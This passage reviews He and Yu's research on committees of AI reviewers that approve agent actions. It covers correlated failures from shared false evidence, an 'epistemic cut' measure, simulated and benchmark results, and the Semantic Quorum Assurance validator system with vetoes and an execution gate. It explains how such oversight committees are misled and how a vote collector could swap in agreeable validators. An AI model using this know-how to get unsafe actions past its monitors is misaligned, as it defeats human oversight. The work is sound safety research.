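Using four different models would reduce one source of correlated error, but all four may still approve an action if they rely on a test report that wrongly shows no deleted files. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes measuring this weakness by listing possible faults, such as a false report or a stale database, and recording which reviewers each fault could affect. The "structural epistemic cut" is the smallest number of faults that together affect enough reviewers to approve an action.

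R needs three approvals, so the cut is the smallest number of faults that can produce three mistaken approvals. If all four reviewers use one test report, the cut is one, because a single false report can mislead them all. If A and B use one report while C and D use another, the cut is two. If each reviewer has a separate report, the cut is three. But if the tests behind all the reports downloaded the wrong code from the same server, the cut is one again.

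He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can't raise the cut if the number of required approvals stays the same, because any faults that reach three of four reviewers still reach three of five. Requiring more approvals can help, but not if one fault reaches every reviewer. R's operators need to change where the reviewers get their information.

The researchers also show that a harmful approval requires at least as many faults as the cut, provided every wrong approval results from a fault on the list and no connection is missing. The score therefore depends on who wrote the list. In one of their comparisons, three copies of a model read three separate sources and have a cut of two under a two-out-of-three rule. The list leaves out faults in the model itself, and adding one that affects all three copies would reduce the cut to one.

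They propose software that calculates the cut twice, once when choosing reviewers and again after the vote, using logs of what each reviewer read. If it is unclear whether two sources are connected, the software treats them as connected. If the cut is too low, the software blocks the action until a changed committee, or one with new evidence, holds a new vote. R could do a simple version of this with the evidence hashes in the votes, although two reports with different hashes may still come from one faulty source.

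The measure has a drawback that He and Yu don't discuss. Suppose all four reviewers read the same four reports. Each report reaches everyone, so the cut is one. But a reviewer who sees all four can notice that one contradicts the others, whereas a reviewer who sees only the false report can't. The measure doesn't account for this, so a committee with a low cut won't necessarily perform badly.

### A simulation and a benchmark

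He and Yu simulated committees of three in which one source of evidence was false. The table shows how often each committee approved an unsafe action.

| Committee | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

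These tests used simulated reviewers, not language models. A reviewer that received false evidence made a mistake with a preset probability, and the "three models" differed in little more than their labels. The results therefore can't show that using different models is useless. One real model might detect that a measurement is a week old when another doesn't. According to He and Yu, the simulation checks only whether their program reproduces the theory.

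They also prepared a benchmark for real models, with 120 decisions about computer systems and company policy. The proposed action is unsafe in 80 of them and safe in 40. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database while three queries are still running on it. A monitoring service wrongly reports no activity, but network records and the database's status report show that people are using it. Each accurate source is enough on its own to reject the deletion.

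The benchmark specifies the same four kinds of committee as the simulation and repeats every task five times. The reviewers don't see one another's evidence or votes. The researchers fixed the tasks and procedure in advance, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a preferred result. But they haven't reported how any model performs, so the benchmark doesn't yet show how often real agents would be wrong together.

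Its design also favours separate evidence. In every unsafe task, one source is false and the other two are true, so two reviewers who read their sources correctly can outvote the third. In practice, two of the three sources might be false. Testing a fifth kind of committee, in which every reviewer reads all three sources, would show whether models can spot the contradiction themselves.

### Varied validators, vetoes and an execution gate

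Before publishing this analysis, He and Yu designed and tested Semantic Quorum Assurance, a remedy for shared model errors. Its agents vote on execution contracts for cloud systems.

1. Code scores the risk of the change. It starts with a base risk b, which depends on how much of the system the change affects, how much privilege it needs, whether anyone can undo it and how sensitive the data is. Missing or stale evidence, U, raises the score to 1 − (1 − b)(1 − ηU), where η is a setting. If b is 0.5 and ηU is 0.3, the score is 0.65.
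2. Code then selects two, four or seven reviewing agents, called validators, with more for riskier changes. It favours validators with good records in the relevant area, but rejects any pair whose past errors are too strongly correlated.
3. Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and runs without direct network access or permission to change anything. It reads the contract and evidence, then signs a vote.
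4. Code adds up the approvals, weighting each validator by its expertise and by a confidence score. The system calculates this score from past performance and other evidence, so a validator can't gain influence simply by claiming to be certain. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk.
5. A validator in a critical role can veto the change by rejecting it with high confidence.
6. A separate execution gate checks the signatures and repeats the selection in step 2. This prevents whoever collected the votes from substituting more agreeable validators.

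The veto matters when only one validator recognises the danger. If the backup reviewer sees that a change would delete the only usable backup, the other validators can't outvote it. But one mistaken or malicious validator with a veto can also block a good change.

He and Yu tested the system on scenarios they generated from templates. The main results cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, each tried five times. The last four rows show what happened when they altered one part of the system.

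| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| The same, without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| The same, without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| The same, without confidence weights | 2.1% | 5.8% |
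| The same, with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The full system approved an unsafe change in about two of 600 attempts. Each decision typically took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds and cost half a cent to eight cents, which would be acceptable for a software release. The researchers didn't measure how well people would have judged the same changes.

### How much diversity contributed

The fall from 21.0% to 0.3% overstates the effect of diversity. The copies all ran a compact model, while the full system could also use two leading models and one specialised in code. Some of the improvement may come from better models. A fairer comparison would include a committee of copies of the strongest model, with the same roles and vetoes.

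The altered versions don't settle the matter either. He and Yu write that removing diversity of both models and roles did the most damage, but they report 6.9% for the version without the diversity requirement, well below the 14.8% for the version whose only change was generic roles. Perhaps the system still chose fairly varied validators even without the requirement. Generic roles did more harm than removing the vetoes or the confidence weights, and also caused the most rejections of safe changes. This suggests that R's operators could gain a lot by giving each reviewer a specific danger to look for, which is easier than finding four unrelated models.

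The researchers also used the recorded votes to simulate stronger correlations between validators. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 2.6% at a correlation of 0.75 and 8.4% at complete correlation. For the copies of the compact model, simulating complete correlation gave 21.0%, the same as their actual result. The copies may therefore have made nearly all their mistakes together, so that extra copies added almost nothing.

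The selection rule uses only correlations between pairs, so it can miss three validators that tend to fail together, as the researchers acknowledge. They also set the weights and confidence scores using 100 scenarios from the same collection of templates as the remaining scenarios, which may have made the remaining ones easier than unfamiliar scenarios. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu themselves say that randomly dividing one family of tasks isn't a sufficient test, and recommend holding back whole families.

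Both researchers work at OpenKedge, and Semantic Quorum Assurance belongs to the same research programme as the theory. They wrote the scenarios, checked the labels and chose the baselines. Their threshold proofs are short enough for a reader to check, and the work of Knight, Leveson and Kohli supports the premise that separate judges share errors, but neither tests whether the method works. A company considering it should want another team to repeat the comparison on real changes, with stronger baselines.

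The system's validators also depend on shared evidence. They may run different models and see different parts of the cloud system's state, but they all receive the evidence that the proposing agent collected, and one control program fetches the rest. If that program supplies a false snapshot, the committee may approve a harmful change even if its members run different models.

R's operators could vary both the models and the evidence. A could read the code, B could examine the test report, and C could study the results of running version 7.3 on a copy of the customer database. If the copy included customers with accounts in two currencies, C would see that their files had disappeared and could submit that run as the failing test that pauses the release.
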